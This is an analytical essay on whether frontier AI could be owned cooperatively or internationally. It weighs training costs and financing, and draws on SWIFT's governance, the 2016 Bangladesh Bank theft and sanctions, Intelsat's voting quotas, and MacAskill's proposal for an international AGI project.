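Ten million users of a general-purpose AI model would have much less in common than a county of farmers. A hospital might want the cooperative to spend its next $100 million on fewer medical errors, a software company on better code, and people in Nairobi on better Swahili. Security researchers might want the model to explain how attacks work, while most other members would prefer it to refuse. A cooperative made up only of hospitals would settle these questions more easily, but then only hospitals would control the model.

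### What a frontier model costs

Scholz and Esposito, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, offer the rural electric cooperatives as a precedent for community-owned computing, but the sums are now much larger. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the all-in cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants a more open alternative to the big labs, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of competing with them. Even a $2 billion training project would cost about as much as the entire sum Roosevelt first set aside for rural electrification, measured in 2020 dollars.

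The cost of building frontier models is likely to keep rising. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) says developers have made AI more capable by using ever more computing, data and power, and warns that the few organisations able to pay may capture all the economic value. In September 2025 OpenAI and its partners described their Stargate project as a $500 billion plan for 10 gigawatts of data centres, or $50 billion a gigawatt. Electric cooperatives plan to spend nearly $29 billion on more than 20 gigawatts of gas power plants, or less than $1.5 billion a gigawatt. At those prices, a data centre costs more than 30 times as much as a gas plant that could power it.

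Suppose a cooperative needed $10 billion for one model, including computing, staff, data and failed experiments. Ten million members would have to pay $1,000 each. If all 42 million people served by electric cooperatives joined in, each would pay about $238. But most of them share a household connection, and the cooperatives supply only about 23 million homes, businesses, schools and farms, which would each owe around $435. Electric cooperatives return about $1.3 billion a year to their members, so paying for the model would take all of their refunds for nearly eight years.

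Few cooperatives have that much money of their own. CHS, a large American farm cooperative, had a little over $10 billion of equity in 2024. One model would use up almost all of it, and CHS would have to sell the grain terminals and refineries that this equity pays for. Crédit Agricole, the French cooperative banking group, has well over €100 billion of capital, but regulators require it to hold most of that against losses on its loans. It also took more than a century to build up that capital and has a subsidiary listed on the stock market. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, according to CBS News, enough to pay for eight such models.

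Still, cooperatives do invest on this scale. The larger electric cooperatives expect to spend $88 billion over the next ten years, or almost $9 billion a year. Anthropic has committed to buying about nine times that total in computing, but $9 billion a year would pay for a substantial attempt at a frontier model. However, banks will lend against power plants and lines, which, unlike a model, can earn money for decades.

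A model goes out of date much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 and removed it from its service for developers in July. The effect on borrowing is severe. The following table shows the yearly payments on a $10 billion loan if ten million members share them equally:

| Interest and term | Total yearly payment | Yearly payment per member |
| --- | --- | --- |
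| 2% over 35 years (the terms farmers had from 1944) | $400 million | $40 |
| 5% over 35 years | $611 million | $61 |
| 2% over 2 years | $5.15 billion | $515 |
| 5% over 2 years | $5.38 billion | $538 |

Cheap credit makes little difference to the cost of the two-year loans. Even at the 1944 rate, each member would pay more than $500 a year, and after repaying the loan, members would need another $10 billion for the next model. If the cooperative stretched the first loan over 35 years to make it affordable, members would still be paying for the model long after they had stopped using it.

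Two years may be too pessimistic an estimate of a model's useful life. An older model might meet the needs of an archive or a clinic for much longer, and some of what researchers learn from one model helps them build the next. Data-centre buildings and power connections can last for decades, although the chips inside need replacing every few years. The electric cooperatives are therefore a better precedent for owning the building than for owning the model. A cooperative could sensibly take out a long-term loan for a data centre, but it would need another source of money for training.

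### What funders would get in return

A government could lend the money, as the US government did to the farmers. In return for its loans, the Rural Electrification Administration could veto a cooperative's choice of manager, supervisor or lawyer. One study from the 1940s compared the cooperatives to district offices of the agency. A government that lent $10 billion for a frontier model would probably want at least as much control. It might require strong security, which would be welcome, but it might also demand access for its armed forces or a ban on foreign members.

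The government could also change its lending terms. At the end of 1972 it announced that it would replace its 2% loans to electric cooperatives with 5% loans, and more than 3,000 people wrote to Washington, most of them to object. The cooperatives could carry on because they already had their lines, but an AI cooperative would need a new loan every year or two, and the government could add conditions each time.

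Selling shares without votes seems better because members would keep control, but the limited return is an obstacle. Suppose the cooperative returns investors' money plus 8% if a model succeeds and nothing if it fails, with a 50% chance of success. Investors would get back an average of 54 cents for each dollar. To break even, they would need successful projects to double their money, and a cooperative that promised this would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary company. Even without votes, investors could pressure members by refusing to fund the next model.

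Large users could pay in advance instead. If 100 banks, hospital groups and government departments each paid $100 million for two years of service, they would raise the $10 billion. This would address several of the usual problems, because nobody could use the model without paying, the contracts would end at about the time the model went out of date, and contributors would get something they needed even if their stake never rose in value. Members of Intelsat, the satellite network, also contributed capital according to their use. Similarly, six cooperative and town-owned power suppliers jointly own a coal plant in Wyoming whose lines serve around two million people.

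But prepayment would give the largest users most of the power. If 12 of the 100 threatened not to renew, the cooperative could lose $1.2 billion, so the other members would probably listen to them regardless of the voting rules. Individuals and small organisations could also have votes, but they couldn't make a comparable threat. Control would be more dispersed than in a corporate lab run by one founder, but mainly among institutions that were already powerful.

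The cooperative could also rent computers instead of buying data centres, but it would still have to pay for the computing each model needs, and suppliers may demand multi-year commitments. The supplier would hold the weights and could cut off the service in a dispute. Scholz and Esposito argue that a democratic AI can't simply rent from the companies it is meant to escape. But Anthropic also depends on Amazon's and Google's computers, so a cooperative that rented would be no more dependent on its suppliers than some competing labs. It could reduce the risk by using two suppliers and keeping its own copy of the weights, though thieves would then have another place to attack.

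Electric cooperatives also depended on suppliers for a long time. In 1960 they bought about 85% of their power, much of it from private companies. Over the next decade they built more plants and raised the share they generated themselves to about 26%. According to the lending agency, a private supplier might lower its prices at the mere suggestion that the government would finance a cooperative power plant.

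Members of an AI cooperative might gain similar bargaining power from a model that could do the work they needed, even if it was a year or two behind the frontier. Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, and accepts that it would not match the budgets of the largest labs. Members of a cooperative on that scale would have no vote over frontier models, but they could switch to the cooperative's model if a lab raised its prices or changed its terms.

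## SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative under central bank oversight

A cooperative of 100 banks, hospital groups and government departments that paid in advance for an AI model would have a lot in common with SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. Its owners compete with one another, and the heaviest users have the most votes, but for about 50 years they have shared a system they all depend on. They don't control it alone, because central banks inspect SWIFT and governments have made it cut off some of its users.

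### Why rival banks built one network

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but never holds or moves the money. Suppose a company in Brazil owes €100,000 to a supplier in Germany. The company's bank keeps euros in an account at a bank in Frankfurt. It uses a SWIFT message to instruct the Frankfurt bank to take €100,000 from that account and pay the supplier. The Frankfurt bank needs a message it can trust before it will act, so it checks that the message is genuine and then changes the balances in its books.

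When banks first needed a secure digital system for such messages, First National City Bank, now Citi, proposed that they all use the one it already had. According to the scholarly chapter *SWIFT* (2025), the other banks mistrusted Citi's intentions and didn't want to rely on a competitor's technology. NCBA CLUSA's *Did you know SWIFT is a cooperative?* reports that 239 institutions in 15 countries founded a cooperative instead in 1973.

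SWIFT was also cheap to use. In the 1980s, sending a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay an exporter) cost $10 to $25 by telex and about 50 cents by SWIFT. Members receive SWIFT's profits mainly as lower prices. Each bank that joined made the network more useful to the others, and SWIFT is now close to a monopoly in international payment messages.

Members have not always welcomed newcomers. Securities firms were admitted from 1987, but fund managers had to wait until 1992, and companies outside finance gained only limited access in 2002. *SWIFT* describes the cooperative as a club whose members trust one another partly because it keeps others out. A club can also use its entry rules to protect its members from competition.

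### Votes that follow use

SWIFT departs from the cooperative principle of one member, one vote. Each paid share carries one vote, and under SWIFT's by-laws of June 2024 a member's shareholding must be proportional to what it pays to use the network. The board reallocates shares at least every three years, when banks whose use has fallen relative to others' must give up shares and those whose use has grown must buy more. Governments also tried this kind of use-weighted voting in the Intelsat satellite network.

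SWIFT had 108,192 shares at the start of 2024 and has valued each at €9,365 since June 2025. On those figures, a bank that paid 2% of the fees would hold about 2,160 shares, worth about €20 million. A small bank might hold only one, which gives it very little say. To gain more power, the large bank would have to use the network more rather than just buy shares, because the by-laws forbid members to transfer shares except in a merger or similar restructuring.

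Many users have no vote. SWIFT connects more than 11,500 organisations but has only about 2,400 shareholders, according to SWIFT's *Position Specification*. Some users aren't eligible to buy shares, and others choose not to, which the by-laws allow until their use of SWIFT would entitle them to five shares. Users without shares can still take part in national user groups, where they discuss operations with SWIFT.

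The shareholders in each country form a national member group, which proposes candidates for the board. Until this autumn the board had up to 25 directors. According to SWIFT, the six countries with the most shares could propose two directors each, the next ten could propose one each, and all the others could propose three between them. All the shareholders then voted. This formula limited any one country to two seats, however heavily its banks used the network. But every director had to work for a shareholder or a related organisation, and the study *SWIFT* concludes that the cooperative's direction tends to suit a few very large, mostly Western banks.

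These rules spread control among banks reasonably well. No bank can run SWIFT alone, and any change to the by-laws needs 75% of the votes cast. But the companies and families whose payments depend on the network have no vote, and neither do most of the banks in poorer countries that make little use of it.

### How central banks oversee SWIFT

A long failure at SWIFT could disrupt payments around the world, so central banks watch it closely even though it isn't a bank. The central banks of the G10, a group of wealthy countries, formalised their oversight in 1997. Nikolaï Boeckx, who heads SWIFT oversight at the National Bank of Belgium, describes the arrangement in Financial Forum. The National Bank of Belgium leads because SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, and a dedicated team at the bank follows SWIFT's activities every day. The other overseers include the US Federal Reserve, the European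 Central Bank and the Bank of Japan.

The central banks divide the work among four groups:

- The Technical Group examines SWIFT's systems and projects.
- The Oversight Group, made up of more senior officials, sets the strategy and makes the decisions.
- The Executive Group takes the overseers' conclusions and recommendations to SWIFT's board and top managers.
- The Oversight Forum brings in central banks from a larger group of countries to discuss the findings and priorities.

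The overseers judge SWIFT against five expectations: that it identify and manage its risks, protect information, keep its service reliable, plan its technology and communicate well with users. For most of this period they couldn't legally compel it to meet any of them. *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2024), a bill by Belgian member of parliament Koen Van den Heuvel to change this, notes that oversight rested mainly on non-binding standards and moral persuasion. The overseers still had some influence over SWIFT because several of them also supervise the banks that own it.

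Belgium's parliament passed the law in April 2025. In *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report*, Vincent Versluys, a risk analyst at the National Bank of Belgium, attributes the change partly to SWIFT's growing use of off-the-shelf technology and partly to geopolitics. The G10 arrangement continues, but the National Bank of Belgium gains stronger powers to demand information and enforce its requirements. The law was due to come into force in early 2026. The bank expected to designate SWIFT as systemically important later that year, which would subject it to all the new duties.

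The law also replaces the cooperative's single board with a management board and a supervisory board, and it requires independent directors to chair the audit, risk and nominations committees. Shareholders approved the new supervisory board in June 2026, subject to regulators' approval, and SWIFT announced the board's members on 8 October. According to Asset Servicing Times' *Swift creates new Supervisory Board*, the board has a chair, four independent directors and ten directors affiliated with shareholders. A separate SWIFT Council is meant to represent shareholders and customers.

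Large banks still dominate SWIFT's board. The biographies in SWIFT's *Supervisory Board* (2026) show that 11 of the 15 members work for commercial banks. The chair is from J.P. Morgan, and another director is from Citi, whose system SWIFT's founders had rejected. Another member sits on the executive board of Germany's Bundesbank, which also helps oversee SWIFT. This brings in expertise, but it blurs the line between SWIFT and its overseers.

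SWIFT's previous board had started its own governance reforms in 2023, so parliament didn't impose all of these changes on unwilling members. But a legislature still decided what kind of board the members must have, and an AI cooperative as important as SWIFT should expect the same.

### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh's central bank keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sends the Fed payment instructions through SWIFT. In February 2016 thieves took control of the central bank's SWIFT connection. They had got into its office network, probably through emails with malicious attachments, and reached the computers that ran its SWIFT software. There they obtained the login details of staff who were allowed to send payments.

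On the evening of Thursday 4 February, after those staff had gone home, the thieves sent the New York Fed 35 payment orders worth about $951 million. The orders came from the expected institution over the expected network with valid credentials, so SWIFT delivered them as usual. The thieves had also installed software that deleted records of the transfers and stopped a printer from producing the confirmations that staff would have read. Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh, and by the time staff understood what had happened, the New York Fed was closed.

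The New York Fed paid five of the orders, worth $101 million, and held back the other 30, partly by luck. Several orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, which prompted a closer check because "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. Another bank queried a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka because the thieves had misspelled "foundation", and that money came back. The remaining $81 million reached accounts in Manila. Much of it disappeared through casinos, and Bangladesh recovered only about $15 million in the first year. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the attack.

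SWIFT replied that nobody had broken into its central network and that customers were responsible for their own systems. Bangladeshi investigators blamed technicians working for SWIFT, saying they had left weaknesses when connecting the bank to a new payment system. SWIFT rejected this. Police said the bank itself had no firewall and used cheap second-hand equipment to connect its computers.

SWIFT's defence was accurate about the network but too narrow, because a bank that receives a message needs to know that the right people sent it. Thieves had already taken about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador in a similar way in January 2015. Former SWIFT directors and managers told Reuters, in a report published in August 2016, that SWIFT had suspected for years that smaller banks' terminals were a weak point and had not dealt with it. The large banks that dominated the board had better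 security and may have seen less need to spend money on other members' problems. If so, weighting votes by use gave the least power to the members whose weak security put everyone at risk.

### Making members prove their security

SWIFT launched its Customer Security Programme a few months after the theft. It still doesn't accept responsibility for members' own systems, but it now sets security rules for them. The first version of the rules, published in 2017, had 16 mandatory controls, and the 2024 version had 25. For example, members must separate their SWIFT computers from the rest of the office network, require a second proof of identity at login, install security updates promptly and look for unusual activity.

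Every year each user files an attestation, a formal statement of which of the controls it meets. At first SWIFT accepted users' word. Since 2021 it has required an independent assessment, either by an outside firm or by the user's own risk or audit staff who don't run the systems being assessed. Other banks can ask to see a user's attestation before they do business with it. SWIFT can report users that fail to attest or comply to their national supervisors. Under the by-laws, the board can also suspend or expel a shareholder that breaks the rules or whose negligence might harm the cooperative.

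SWIFT reported that 94% of its customers, which sent more than 99% of its messages, had attested by the end of 2018. About 660 of its roughly 11,000 customers had not, and thieves need to breach only one. Those customers sent less than 1% of the messages, so they were mostly small institutions, the kind that the thieves had been attacking. An attestation can also be wrong, especially if an employee assesses their own employer.

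Evidence from later attacks is more encouraging. In October 2017 hackers tried to move about $60 million out of Taiwan's Far Eastern International Bank. The bank recovered nearly all of it. SWIFT said in 2019 that the typical fraudulent transfer had shrunk from more than $10 million to between $250,000 and $2 million. Since the Bangladesh theft in 2016, no outside hackers are known to have stolen as much through a bank's SWIFT connection.

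The programme probably deserves some of the credit, but how much is unclear. Banks that received payment orders also became more suspicious, and North Korean hackers found easier targets in cryptocurrency, where they stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The controls did little to stop dishonest staff. In 2018 India's Punjab National Bank disclosed a fraud of around $1.8 billion in which employees had sent unauthorised guarantees over SWIFT for years without recording them in the bank's main accounts.

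### Iran, Russia and neutrality

SWIFT has repeatedly disconnected banks because of government decisions, though it says it is strictly neutral. The best-known cases involve Iran and Russia. In March 2012 the European Union banned messaging services for Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT cut off about 30 of them two days later. Many returned in 2016 after a deal over Iran's nuclear programme, but SWIFT suspended some again in November 2018, after the United States left the deal. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union ordered the removal of seven Russian banks with ten days' notice, and of three more in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

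The members did not vote on whether to exclude the banks in any of these cases. *SWIFT* calls the network a choke point that governments can use as a political tool. On this reading, states have captured the cooperative, because they can use it against some of the institutions it exists to serve. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, SWIFT also gave American authorities access to data about its users' transactions, including those of Europeans. Most members learned of this only when newspapers revealed it in 2006. SWIFT responded to the uproar by reorganising its data centres so that messages within Europe could stay in Europe.

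The opposing view is that SWIFT was obeying the law, as any company should. European governments adopted the 2012 and 2022 bans publicly, and SWIFT, as a Belgian cooperative, has no right to exempt itself. If its members could overrule governments, a group of banks would be deciding whether to help finance a war. The sanctioned banks could also go to court. Bank Mellat of Iran persuaded an EU court in 2013 that the evidence against it was inadequate. However, the governments' appeal lasted until February 2016, by which time the nuclear deal had lifted most of the restrictions, so winning the case did little for the bank in practice.

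The view that SWIFT is accountable to lawful authority fits 2012 and 2022 well, but it doesn't fit 2018. That year, the European Union had not restored its own ban and had told European companies not to comply with the renewed American sanctions. SWIFT suspended the banks anyway, after the US Treasury warned that SWIFT could face penalties. A foreign government got what it wanted from SWIFT without an order from the country where SWIFT is based.

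Even this was not a clear case of capture against the members' interests. The banks with the most SWIFT shares need access to dollars, and American penalties on SWIFT would have hurt them far more than losing some Iranian customers. If the members had voted, they would probably have outvoted the Iranian banks and chosen to comply.

### What an AI cooperative could copy

SWIFT makes it plausible that rivals could own an AI model together if they feared depending on one of their number. Banks that refused to rely on Citi in the 1970s might be just as unwilling to rely on a competitor's AI system. But SWIFT had an easier task. Its members mostly wanted the same thing, a cheap and reliable way to send standard messages, and they could expand the network gradually. SWIFT's shares are worth about €1 billion in total, roughly a tenth of what a cooperative might need for a single frontier model.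 The owners of a model would also have to agree on which requests it should refuse, while SWIFT doesn't have to decide what its members may say to their customers.

The security problem grows with membership. Suppose each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that hackers will take over its connection, and that these risks are independent. With 100 members, the chance of at least one break-in a year is about 10%. With 11,500 members, at least one is almost certain, and the expected number is 11 or 12. Some members would be less careful than others, and a few weak ones could make the figure much higher.

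An AI cooperative could limit the damage by keeping the weights in one well-protected place and letting members use the model only through a monitored service. A hacker who took over a hospital's account could then misuse the model only until someone noticed and the cooperative closed the account. The cooperative could also hold unusual requests for a second check, as the New York Fed did with 30 of the 35 orders. If each member had its own copy of the weights, a single break-in could let a thief keep the model permanently. In either case, the cooperative would need security rules from the start and the power to inspect members and disconnect any that broke the rules. SWIFT introduced such rules only after the thefts, more than 40 years after it was founded.

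An AI cooperative could also invite outside inspection before any law required it. SWIFT's overseers worked for almost three decades without binding powers, but they had regular access to the board, and their staff understood the technology. The closest equivalent for AI would be a group of national AI security institutes, led by the one in the cooperative's home country. But central banks could rely on their authority over SWIFT's owners, while an AI institute might have no authority over the hospitals or companies that owned a model, so it would need enforceable powers sooner.

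Member votes would not protect the model from the government of the country where its computers were, or from a government that controlled something its members needed. The American government could order a cooperative in the United States to cut off its members in another country, just as it could a corporate lab. Moving to Belgium might not help if the cooperative still needed American chips. Some countries that fear exclusion from SWIFT have turned to alternatives, including Russia's messaging system and one that China built for payments in its currency. Members of an AI cooperative who expected to lose access in a crisis would have a similar reason to keep a second model at home.

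## Intelsat and the proposals to copy it for advanced AI

Governments influence SWIFT from outside, through central banks and sanctions, but they were members of Intelsat, the global satellite network founded in 1964. They or their national telecom bodies paid for the satellites, owned them jointly and had votes roughly in proportion to their use. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Intelsat was a treaty organisation rather than a cooperative, but its users owned it, as in a cooperative. Researchers have since proposed a similar organisation for the most advanced AI.

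### How countries shared a satellite network

The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone but chose not to. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain why in *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very powerful AI. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and more influence in developing countries. It also expected that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise build a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries. Congress therefore passed a law in 1962 to create COMSAT. The company began in February 1963 as a privately owned corporation with a mandate to set up a global system together with other countries, according to its history of its first 15 years (COMSAT, 1978). Telecom carriers and the general public each held half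 its shares.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed Intelsat's founding agreement in August 1964. Each government either joined directly or named a communications body to hold its stake. West Germany named its state post office, and the United States named COMSAT. A German who phoned New York by satellite therefore had no vote at Intelsat, only in elections for the government that ran the post office. Americans could buy shares in COMSAT, but these gave them a vote only in that company.

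The full terms appear in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The members expected to spend $200 million on building the system, and each paid a fixed percentage, called its quota, based on its expected share of traffic. France's 6.1% came to $12.2 million. All users of the satellites, including members, then paid charges that covered running costs, repaid the capital and added a return on it. If repayments and returns came to $10 million in a year, France would receive $610,000, however many calls its people had made. A country that used the network less than expected would in effect earn money from those that used it more.

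Members also shared technical knowledge. Companies in any member country could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts royalty-free, as long as they used them for Intelsat's satellites. The agreement made an exception for rocket and launch technology. The United States kept this to itself while sharing the commercial technology, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent.

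COMSAT was both Intelsat's largest member and its manager, which gave it a conflict of interest. A committee of members set general policy and had to approve launches and any contract above $500,000, but the other members depended on COMSAT to prepare the budgets, recommend the type of satellite and evaluate the bids. Intelsat still moved quickly under this arrangement. It launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the agreement, partly because COMSAT had already ordered it. The network reached every continent in 1969.

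### When the United States needed its allies' votes

Each member's votes on the committee equalled its quota. MacAskill and Hadshar put the initial American quota at 60.1%, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0%, which is probably right because only that figure makes the quotas add up to 100%. Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than 50.6%, close to the minimum of 50.5% that MacAskill and Hadshar give. If it had started at 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%, and the United States would have lost its majority.

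| Founding members | Share of votes |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 61.0% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5% |
| European members together | 30.5% |

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone, although a meeting was valid only if members holding another 8.5% of the votes attended. For 14 kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellite and the rate of charges, it needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, this requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these matters, such as budgets, contracts and launches.

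Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least four more points from Europe to reach 12.5%. Britain could supply them alone with its 8.4%, as could France or West Germany with 6.1% each. After 60 days, however, the United States needed only 8.5%, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but couldn't stop it if those three countries supported it. The United States had insisted on including all three in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. The allies together held only 39%, so they could never pass a decision the United States opposed.

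Europe's influence was also likely to shrink. If newcomers from outside Europe took 10% of the votes, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would drop to 7.65%, giving the two groups 17.65% together. The United States could then get the 12.5% it needed from them without any European votes. The committee took most of its decisions unanimously, so the thresholds probably mattered mainly because everyone knew who would win a vote if the talks failed.

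### How the allies gained power and Intelsat left public hands

The 1964 agreement was temporary. The United States got a quick start and control over the early technical choices, and in return accepted that it would have to renegotiate later, when it expected to lose influence. Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and that agreement took effect in February 1973. The text is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

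The new agreement capped any member's voting share on the board at 40%, however much it used the satellites, and divided the excess equally among the others. An important decision needed either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three members regardless of their voting shares. With 40%, the United States could block a two-thirds majority, but on a board of 20, 17 other members could outvote it. Each country also had one vote in a new assembly, which could recommend general policy and decide on changes to the treaty. COMSAT's management contract ran out in 1979, and Intelsat's own director general took over.

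These changes suggest that partners who accept poor terms at the start can win better ones later. But the American lead in satellites was shrinking at the time, and the 1964 agreement had already committed the United States to letting every member help decide general policy. Countries that joined an AI project on the same promise would be taking a bigger risk. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading country might be further ahead when talks resumed and have less reason to make concessions.

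Members could build rival satellites as long as they consulted Intelsat, whose assembly could object but could not stop them. Regional networks became serious competitors in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat had to cut its prices on busy routes, and because it charged every country the same rates, developing countries also benefited. Rich members now had alternatives and little reason to keep supporting the service. After the Cold War, the United States also cared less about using satellite service to win over developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

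This was a kind of demutualisation, the conversion of a member-owned body into an investor-owned one. Shared ownership had lasted 37 years, so it was hardly a failure. But the countries that relied on Intelsat most had neither the most votes nor the most alternatives to it. An AI project could have the same problem if its richest members learned to build good models without it.

### MacAskill's proposal for AI

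MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat proves countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. They think it is a better precedent for AI than the more familiar Manhattan Project, which made a weapon, or the CERN laboratory, which does pure research, because people will mostly use advanced AI commercially. Intelsat also let one country keep the largest share while giving its allies some influence, an arrangement MacAskill and Hadshar consider essential if the United States is to agree. They add that a joint project can change which technology gets built. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on Earth, which needed simpler ground stations and suited poorer countries better than the system AT&T had planned.

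They say only that governments should consider this model if they want an international project to develop AGI, not that such a project is the right approach. MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. He tentatively favours the idea, but presents the work as unfinished and says he is almost certainly wrong about the details.

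MacAskill proposes nine democracies as founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of computer chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that follow the project's rules would share 10%, even if they don't join. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would not get votes. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop the models, much as Intelsat hired COMSAT and its contractors.

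Members would agree not to train any model using more than 10^27 calculations without the project's permission. Countries outside the project that accepted this limit would get cheap access to some of its models and a share of its profits. Those that refused would lose all trade in AI. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with emergency switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that no single government could run the model alone.

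Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major ones, such as which values to train into the model and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and the other eight founders would together have 67%, just enough. If any of those eight with more than a third of a percentage point of the votes withheld its support, the United States would need votes from later members.

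A gap in the draft treaty could undo this protection. In MacAskill's summary of the proposal, the United States has 52% of the votes, but the treaty ties votes to equity and denies votes to companies. If companies bought their full 23% of the equity and the project counted only equity that carries votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to make every major decision alone. The summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that rule.

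### How much power a majority shareholder would have

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose five members, A to E, hold 52%, 15%, 13%, 10% and 10% of the votes. Under simple majority, A decides every vote alone, and the other four can't change the result.

If decisions need 67%, A can no longer act alone. It can win with B, since 52 and 15 make 67, or with any two of C, D and E. It can't win with C alone, because that makes only 65. A still has a veto, because the other four have only 48% between them.

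The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often each member's vote is decisive. The calculation starts with a list of every combination of members that could win. There are 12 here, and all of them include A:

- A and B, joined by any of C, D and E or none of them, which gives eight combinations.
- A with two or three of C, D and E but without B, which gives four.

A member is decisive in a combination if the others would lose without it. A is decisive in all 12. B is decisive in the four where it joins A and at most one other member. C, D and E are each decisive in two. Each member's index is its share of the 22 decisive votes.

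| Member | Share of votes | Times decisive | Banzhaf index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 52% | 12 | 55% |
| B | 15% | 4 | 18% |
| C | 13% | 2 | 9% |
| D | 10% | 2 | 9% |
| E | 10% | 2 | 9% |

Raising the threshold from a simple majority to 67% cuts A's index from 100% to 55%. At that threshold, B has twice C's power despite holding only two more points, and C's three extra points over D give it no advantage. If B sold one point to C, so that each held 14%, A and B could no longer reach 67% by themselves. A would then always need two partners, and its index would fall to 48%. Countries negotiating an AI treaty would therefore need to check which combinations of members could win, instead of just bargaining for more points.

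The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic among allies. If B almost always sides with A, A has far more power than 55% suggests. The index also doesn't show how hard it is to block a decision. A can block one alone, but B and at least two of the other three members would have to refuse together to block A.

Whether A's veto makes people safer depends on what the members are voting on. If releasing a model requires 67% of the vote, the veto gives A an extra chance to stop a dangerous one. If withdrawing a model already in use requires 67%, A can keep it running against everyone else's wishes. MacAskill's emergency switches would help in that case if each founder could use them alone, but the proposal doesn't make clear whether they could. A founder with such a switch could also threaten to use it in an unrelated trade dispute.

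### Security, American interests and monopoly

A joint project would have to trust more governments with its secrets than a single lab does. MacAskill accepts that this could make it less secure than a project run by the United States alone, though he thinks government involvement could make it more secure than private labs. Intelsat could share satellite designs and withhold rockets, but an AI developer can't separate the useful and dangerous parts so neatly, because the same weights might help both a drug company and a military hacker. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full technical access to a small group of founders and less to everyone else. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but members without full access would have to vote on models they couldn't properly inspect. MacAskill also concedes that his list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as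 perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

The United States might also have little reason to join. Its companies already lead in AI, whereas in 1964 it needed allies because a global satellite network required ground stations and radio frequencies around the world. MacAskill replies that allies could share the costs, supply talented researchers and secure the supply of chips. They could also put pressure on the United States. For example, the Dutch government could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, which advanced chip factories can't currently replace. MacAskill admits that many such threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to act very differently if they believe AGI is close.

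He also points out that the United States would give up little, because it would still control most decisions. The US government would therefore find the proposal easier to accept, but everyone else would gain less from it. American companies might object more strongly than the government. They would keep some work as contractors but lose the right to train their own frontier models freely, and Anthropic and SpaceX now have public shareholders who invested expecting them to have that right.

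The ban on outside training is the most serious problem for spreading control. MacAskill wants a monopoly because competing labs may feel unable to slow down, and he thinks being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. But he lists concentration of power among his main worries about the idea. Today a customer who dislikes one lab's model can use another's, and a government can buy from several. Under the ban, they would all depend on one project, in which the United States could decide most questions alone. Intelsat's members could eventually build rival satellites and cables, whereas a country that built a rival frontier model would break the treaty.

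MacAskill answers that the realistic alternative may concentrate control even more. If the American government took over AGI development by itself, no ally would have a vote, so a 48% minority with a say over the model's values and release would be a real improvement. An Intelsat for AGI looks less favourable if the alternative is several private labs competing under regulation, or Bostrom's open investment model. The case for it therefore depends heavily on how likely a purely American project is.

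Outsiders harmed by Intelsat or the proposed AI project modeled on it would have little recourse. Intelsat's founding agreement prevented members from claiming damages from one another when a satellite failed, and the permanent agreement provided for legal immunities. MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't mention compensation for people harmed by the project's models. A patient who receives dangerous medical advice from a corporate lab's model can at least sue the lab. To offer similar recourse, governments would have to waive the project's immunity or set up a fund to pay claims.

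### Partnerships without the United States

Other researchers would leave out the United States. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of what they call bridge powers, countries with substantial AI talent and computing but too little to compete alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They argue that everyone else must either depend on foreign models or use less AI and fall behind.

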